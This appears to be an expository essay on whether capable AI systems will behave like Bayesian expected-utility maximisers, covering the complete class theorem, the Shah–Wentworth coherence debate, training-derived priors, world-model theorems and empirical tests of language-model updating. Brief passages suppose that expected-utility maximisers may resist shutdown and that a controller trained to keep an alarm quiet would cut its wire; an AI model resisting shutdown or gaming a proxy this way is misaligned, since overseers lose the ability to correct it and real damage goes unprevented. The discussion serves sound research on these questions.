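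Simpson (2022), in *On that example of Robins and Ritov*, thinks Bayesian inference does not need fixing. In his view, Bayes' theorem describes what the sample shows, and drawing a conclusion about the whole population requires extra information about how the sample arose. He keeps a simple prior, uses the resulting probabilities to predict new samples, and uses the testing probabilities only at that stage. The result resembles the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, but each observation is shrunk towards the prior mean, so the two are close only if the prior is very spread out. If each description occurs only once and the observations have variance 1, the shrinkage is 1% for a prior with a standard deviation of 10, and 50% for a standard deviation of 1.

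The example has changed some minds. *The trouble with Bayes (draft)* is by a self-described former "hardcore" Bayesian who had dismissed earlier cases in which Bayesian methods fail to converge as mathematical curiosities, but could not ignore this one.

This is consistent with the complete class theorem. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate can exceed 1, but a proportion can't, so a rule that replaces such estimates with 1 dominates it under squared error. If there are finitely many possible descriptions, the fault rates form a compact set and the theorem applies, so some Bayes-optimal rule does at least as well as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator whatever the fault rates are. Robins and Ritov's result implies that when the number of possible descriptions far exceeds the sample size, the prior behind that rule has to change with the testing probabilities. That prior therefore isn't a belief about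 the machines, and neither was the minimax operator's supporting prior, which also changed when she got a new test.

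## Does the theorem show that capable AI will act like a Bayesian?

The theorem can't show this on its own, because it concerns decision rules and not the processes that produce them. Arbital's page on coherence theorems supplies a premise about those processes. Whatever made an AI very advanced, it suggests, will also have removed the self-defeating behaviour that humans can recognise, such as paying to trade in a circle. The AI "will probably look to us like it is behaving in a way" that fits a consistent utility function and probabilities. The argument has three steps:

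1. The process that makes an AI very capable removes any dominated behaviour that humans can see.
2. Undominated behaviour is optimal for some prior and some utility function.
3. So a very capable AI will look to humans as if it had both.

Step 1 is plausible where waste is easy to spot, since developers can train it away. But step 2 requires that no available rule dominates the AI's, which is a much stronger condition than nobody having noticed one that does. For example, the machine operator's plan was dominated when she used a separate minimax rule for each of two jobs, but few people would spot that by watching her. An AI with thousands of possible observations could follow many dominated rules that would look fine to us. The wording "look to us" therefore makes the conclusion more likely to be true, but less useful for predicting what the AI will do.

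Thornley's objection applies here too, since an AI with gaps in its preferences can avoid dominated plans without having a single utility function.

### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that coherence does not imply that an AI will pursue goals or be dangerous unless we make further assumptions. He was responding to people who reasoned from arguments like this one that an intelligent AI would be coherent, that a coherent AI would pursue goals, and that such an AI would be dangerous. His reason was that, for any AI, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to the entire course of events that the AI's behaviour brings about and 0 to every other. The AI maximises expected utility under this function, whatever it does.

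Even with ordinary losses, a system can be coherent and harmless. A relay that stops the operator's machine whenever the alarm sounds follows an undominated rule, which is Bayes-optimal for a range of priors. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, warn that expected-utility maximisers may resist shutdown, and may bring about outcomes people dislike if their preferences conflict with ours. The relay does neither, because it has no plans and can only run or stop one machine. Whether the warning applies to a system therefore depends on its preferences and abilities as well as its coherence.

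John Wentworth disagreed with part of this. Shah had mainly discussed von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which he had seen people misuse most often. That theorem starts from preferences between lotteries whose probabilities are given. Wentworth considers Wald's and Savage's theorems more important, because they derive an agent's probabilities from its choices. The contrast is less sharp than he suggests, since Wald's theorem also takes some probabilities as given (the likelihoods and the coins). He also reads these theorems as setting a definite standard of failure, in which a system that doesn't act like an expected-utility maximiser wastes some resource.

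Suppose a delivery robot uses one unit of charge to save two minutes on its morning round, then accepts a five-minute delay in the afternoon to save one unit. If it had made the opposite choice both times, it would have finished three minutes sooner with the same charge left. No value for a unit of charge explains both choices, because the first makes sense only if a unit is worth at most two minutes, and the second only if it is worth at least five. So not every robot maximises expected utility, if utility depends only on total time and remaining charge.

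Shah could answer that the robot may prefer quick mornings. But he accepted Wentworth's point about resources, and agreed that the theorems restrict an AI's behaviour if we assume that it wants some resource and doesn't mind how that resource gets spent. He complained that people left this assumption out, which had misled him and others into thinking that AI risk followed from a few axioms that are hard to deny. Wentworth answered that in practice the resource is often obvious. A bacterium, for instance, has to use energy efficiently, so he expected the theorems to yield predictions about how it searches for food that experiments could disprove. By the end of the exchange, Wentworth thought that they basically agreed.

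They also agreed that Shah's trick works less well if we know what a system would do in every situation, including those that never arise. This is true only if the utility function cannot refer to the system's own actions. Otherwise, we can assign utility 1 to every history in which the system follows its policy and 0 to the rest, which makes any deterministic policy optimal. The lemma on unconstrained priors gives the same result by varying the states instead of the utilities.

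Wentworth also has doubts about the known theorems. An idealised financial market wastes nothing, but in general it doesn't behave like any single expected-utility maximiser. The theorems don't cover agents with private information, such as a bookmaker who changes his odds for no reason that an outsider can see. Wentworth trusts expected utility mainly because many different results support it, and he suspects that the right theorem hasn't been found yet.

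### A prior that comes from training

There is a more direct route from training to Bayesian behaviour, and it doesn't use dominance. Suppose developers train a system on a long series of tasks. For each task they pick a state $\theta$ at random with probability $\pi(\theta)$. The system sees an observation $x$ with probability $P(x \mid \theta)$ and takes the action $\delta(x)$, and the developers adjust it to reduce its average loss. Over many tasks, that average approaches

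$$\sum_\theta \pi(\theta) \sum_x P(x \mid \theta)\, L(\theta, \delta(x)) = r(\pi, \delta).$$

This is the average risk of the rule $\delta$, with the distribution of training tasks as the prior. A system that minimises it is Bayes-optimal by definition. After every observation that occurs in training, the system also takes an action with the lowest expected loss under the updated probabilities, by the algebra that connected planning to updating. Nobody has to program Bayes' theorem or the frequency of each state into the system.

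Suppose each task involves a new coin, whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The system sees some tosses $x$ and forecasts the next one, and its loss is the log loss. Let $m(y \mid x)$ be the Bayesian probability that the next result is $y$. The expected loss of a forecast $f$ is then

$$-\sum_y m(y \mid x) \ln f(y) = -\sum_y m(y \mid x) \ln m(y \mid x) + \sum_y m(y \mid x) \ln \frac{m(y \mid x)}{f(y)}.$$

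The first sum on the right doesn't depend on the forecast. The second is never negative and is zero only if $f$ equals $m$. So the best forecast is the Bayesian one, which for $h$ heads in $t$ tosses is $(h+1)/(t+2)$. After 3 heads in 10 tosses, a perfectly trained system forecasts 1/3, although its training data contained no probabilities.

The training prior has a better claim to be called a prior than a supporting prior does, because it is the actual frequency of each kind of task, which the developers may know. The hyperplane argument finds weights for a rule that has already been chosen, and those weights may not correspond to anything in the world or in the agent. The derivation also doesn't need randomised rules or any condition on the number of states.

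Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind set out this argument in 2019 for systems whose memory lets them learn within a single task. In 2020 Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues tested it on small neural networks, using prediction and gambling problems with known Bayes-optimal solutions. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like those solutions.

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, again with log loss. The ideal result of this training would be Bayesian about the text, but not necessarily about what the text describes. For example, if people who make up sequences of coin tosses avoid long runs of heads, a perfect predictor of their writing would expect tails after a run of heads, even though a real coin would be no more likely to land tails.

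### What training doesn't settle

Real training stops short of the minimum average loss, so a trained system can be almost Bayes-optimal on average and still respond terribly to a rare observation. The average weights the loss after each observation $x$ by its probability $m(x)$. If a system's average loss is $\varepsilon$ above the minimum, its expected loss after observing $x$ can therefore be up to $\varepsilon/m(x)$ higher than necessary. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and an observation occurs once in 10,000 tasks, the extra loss after that observation can be as high as 10.

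The derivation also covers only the tasks that the developers used. Suppose they train a controller on machines of which six in ten are faulty, so that the best rule is to stop every machine without looking at the test. If a factory later uses the controller where only one machine in ten is faulty, its average loss is 0.9, compared with 0.26 for following the test. Training on factories with many different fault rates would help if the controller could observe enough machines to work out its factory's fault rate. If an observation never occurs in training, the system's response to it has no effect on the average loss there.

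Training also doesn't determine what the system is trying to achieve. Suppose that in every training task the alarm sounds exactly when there is a fault, and stopping a faulty machine silences it. Then a controller that aims to prevent damage behaves the same in training as one that aims to keep the alarm quiet, and both reach the lowest possible loss. If they later get the chance to cut the alarm's wire, only the second controller has a reason to cut it.

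The loss itself may also reward the wrong thing. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), researchers trained models to imitate different teachers in games that involve asking questions to identify a hidden circuit or a person's taste in films. The models that imitated Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, had the lowest losses on new examples, yet that teacher had succeeded in only 0.2% of its circuit games. It was the easiest teacher to predict, partly because it was repetitive, opening 38% of its film games with the same question.

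### What reliable success requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that succeeds often enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, and that an outsider can recover this knowledge from its choices.

They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can always see the current state. The probability $P$ of moving to a given next state depends only on the present state and action, and never changes. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other. It follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input, and a goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. For every goal with up to $n$ steps, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the highest possible. Its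 choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability, with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 for $n = 101$ and 0.006 for $n = 10{,}001$. Even if $\delta$ is 0.9, an agent that maintains that modest level of success on goals with 10,001 steps must know the probability to within 0.018. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If $P$ is 0.001, $\delta$ is 0.1 and $n$ is 101, the error can be nearly five times $P$.

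The proof uses choices that work like bets. Suppose a robot must run a machine 100 times, and its first action commits it to a goal of either at most $k$ breakdowns or more than $k$. If the machine breaks down with probability 0.2, the best choice is "more than $k$" up to $k = 19$ and "at most $k$" from $k = 20$. An observer who sees where the robot switches can infer that the probability is about 0.2. A robot that makes some mistakes may switch a little early or late, which is why the bound depends on $\delta$.

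We would learn much less from knowing that an agent avoids dominated rules. A robot that bets on more than 40 breakdowns follows an admissible, or undominated, rule, because its choice would be best for a machine that broke down half the time. But if the true probability is 0.2, the robot wins less than once in 100,000 attempts, while the other bet almost always wins, so it fails Richens and colleagues' requirement by a huge margin. Admissibility requires only that no alternative be better across all the environments an agent might face, so a rule can qualify by doing well in an environment the agent isn't in. A performance requirement compares the agent with the best policy in its actual environment.

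Richens and colleagues draw a similar contrast with Savage's theorem, which fits beliefs and utilities to an agent's preferences. One may be able to fit them even to an agent that acts purely at random and has learned nothing. Their own theorem requires no axioms of rationality, but it requires goals with several steps. They prove that an agent can be perfect at achieving immediate goals without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

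They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about what the agents had learned. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents mastered longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments they can only partly observe. For randomising agents, $\delta$ must be below 1/2, because a robot can achieve at least half the best possible rate without knowing anything about the machine. One of the two goals in each bet always comes true, so the robot wins half the time by tossing a fair coin between them. Cifuentes also shows that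 choices between only two lists of sub-goals are enough and give a better bound, with an error that shrinks like $(\log n)/n$.

These theorems establish that the agent has knowledge of its environment, which is different from a prior. The transition probabilities are fixed, and neither theorem covers how the agent came to know them or how it would revise its estimates of them. Richens and colleagues add that the agent's policy contains a world model only in the sense that someone could extract one, and that the agent may not use it to plan. If we assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible as judged by its own model of the world, accurate or not, their method recovers that model. The recovered model is closer to a Bayesian's beliefs, but this argument assumes from the start that the agent has beliefs.

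### Do language models update like Bayesians?

Researchers have also tested existing systems directly. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) studied how language models learn from examples in a prompt. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the order of some coin tosses carries no information. Her probability of heads must then be the same for the next toss as for the tenth from now. If she imagines different results for the tosses in between, forecasts the tenth toss after each imagined series and averages those forecasts, she must get her original probability. The forecasts of any Bayesian who regards the order as irrelevant have this property, called the *martingale property*.

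They showed models 50 results from a coin with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 chance of heads, and had them generate 25 or 100 more. They then checked whether the generated results drifted further than those of a Bayesian program would. The models included Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4. Most models passed over 25 results, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common over 100 results. When the data were readings with bell-curve errors, every model in the test except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test about patients with symptoms and diseases. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, uncertainty also shrank more slowly than it should have as the data grew.

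Falck and colleagues concluded that this kind of learning isn't Bayesian. Their tests show only that the models didn't treat the order of the data as irrelevant. A model that generates text one token at a time always defines a probability distribution over whole texts, so its forecasts are consistent with some belief about sequences, perhaps that coins change over time. That belief was wrong for these data. Passing the tests wouldn't have shown that a model was rational either, because forecasting the observed frequency also passes, and that rule is dominated. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) follows up these tests using the probabilities a model gives to each possible result, which removes sampling noise.

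Imran and colleagues tested the size of each update. By Bayes' theorem, new evidence should change the logarithm of the odds between two hypotheses by the logarithm of the ratio of their likelihoods. They measured both quantities in models that had completed only the first stage of training, using 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and earlier conversation. The correlation between the two was 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 140 million parameters and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion. Larger models generally, but not always, had higher correlations.

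But every model changed its odds too little. On average, that Qwen model's changes in log odds were about 0.48 times what they should have been. At that rate, an alarm that should multiply the odds of a fault by four only doubles them. Imran and colleagues also caution that the probability a model gives to some words may not be the belief that guides its actions.

Larger models can make the opposite mistake. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed seven models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 tosses of a biased coin, one at a time. The correct forecast was the formula $(h+1)/(t+2)$ again. Small models stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. In another test, the models used a person's ratings of 50 films to work out which of four types of viewer the person was, then predicted the rating of another film. Larger models were better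 at identifying the type, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. (The Bayesian program had more detailed information about each type, so some gap was to be expected.)

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the beliefs that language models state during games with beliefs decoded from their internal activity. Early in a game, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' theorem much more closely than the stated ones, but both departed further from it as the game went on.

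### Reasoning and tools

Most of those tests did not let the models reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared models with and without the ability to reason at length first. They first looked for Dutch books in the models' forecasts of real events, using 30 sets of related questions. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the sets were usually open to a Dutch book. Asking the questions in one conversation reduced this to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. So a model can be coherent within a conversation without having the same beliefs in every conversation.

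The main tests were a game of twenty questions about animals and a task with invented proteins. In the protein task, the prompt gave a prior over eight classes of protein and the exact probabilities of all measurements. The model chose up to six experiments and updated its probabilities after each. Without reasoning, all five models tested updated badly. By the end, each assigned the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments.

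With reasoning, the three newer models came close to the exact answers in the protein task, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program throughout. Their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. A harder version had no formula for the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but, with no way to run one, made up the results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program. Such tasks combine two skills that *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* separates. It finds that extended reasoning greatly improves how models draw conclusions from evidence, but only modestly improves how they choose which evidence to gather.

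These results show that a capable model can calculate a posterior when a prompt supplies the prior and the likelihoods and asks for one. A statistician who dislikes Bayesian methods could do the same, so this ability doesn't imply that the model will update that way when nobody asks it to. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), language models judged a case after hearing from a prosecution or a defence. They departed from Bayesian updating even when the prompt told them to follow it, though large models could imitate several biased ways of updating, including motivated reasoning, when researchers specified the details.

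### Training models to imitate a Bayesian

If ordinary training doesn't produce Bayesian behaviour, developers can train for it. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Sha and colleagues had models recommend flights to simulated customers over five rounds. In each round, a model picked one of three flights and then learned which one the customer preferred. To do well, it had to infer how much the customer cared about price, duration, stops and departure time. A Bayesian program that began with equal probabilities for all 624 possible customers was right 81% of the time after five rounds. Eight language models scored between 37% and 58%, human volunteers scored 47%, and guessing would have scored 33%.

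The researchers then trained three of the smaller models further in two ways. One set of training examples showed an assistant that always recommended the flight the customer wanted. The other showed the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes.

| Model | Before further training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
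| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

With unlimited examples and perfect training, the correct answers should have been enough, because the forecast with the lowest log loss is the Bayesian probability of each answer. The gap between the last two columns shows how far real training can fall short. A likely reason is that the correct answers are noisy. In the first round, nothing in the conversation reveals what the customer wants, so the correct answer is almost random given what the model can see, but the model has all the information that the Bayesian program's guess depends on. The Bayesian training also carried over to choosing hotels and to shopping on a website with real products.

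*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses the Gemma models from the flight experiment to examine whether such a model has Bayesian beliefs or only acts as if it did. The model trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian program's choice 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers. When the model trained on Bayesian guesses disagreed with the program, it usually favoured the program's second choice over its third.

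They then trained simple decoders to read the customer's likely preferences from the models' internal activity. The decoded beliefs were closer to the Bayesian program's in the model trained on the program's guesses. To test whether that model used these beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues altered its internal activity to insert a particular prior about the customer. Its recommendations changed to some extent in the way the new prior required, though no single layer of the network was responsible. Transferring its beliefs into the other model also brought the other model's recommendations closer to the Bayesian program's, but not as close as those of the model the beliefs came from. These experiments provide some independent evidence that a prior helps produce the choices of the model trained on the program's guesses, and no complete class theorem can provide evidence of this kind.
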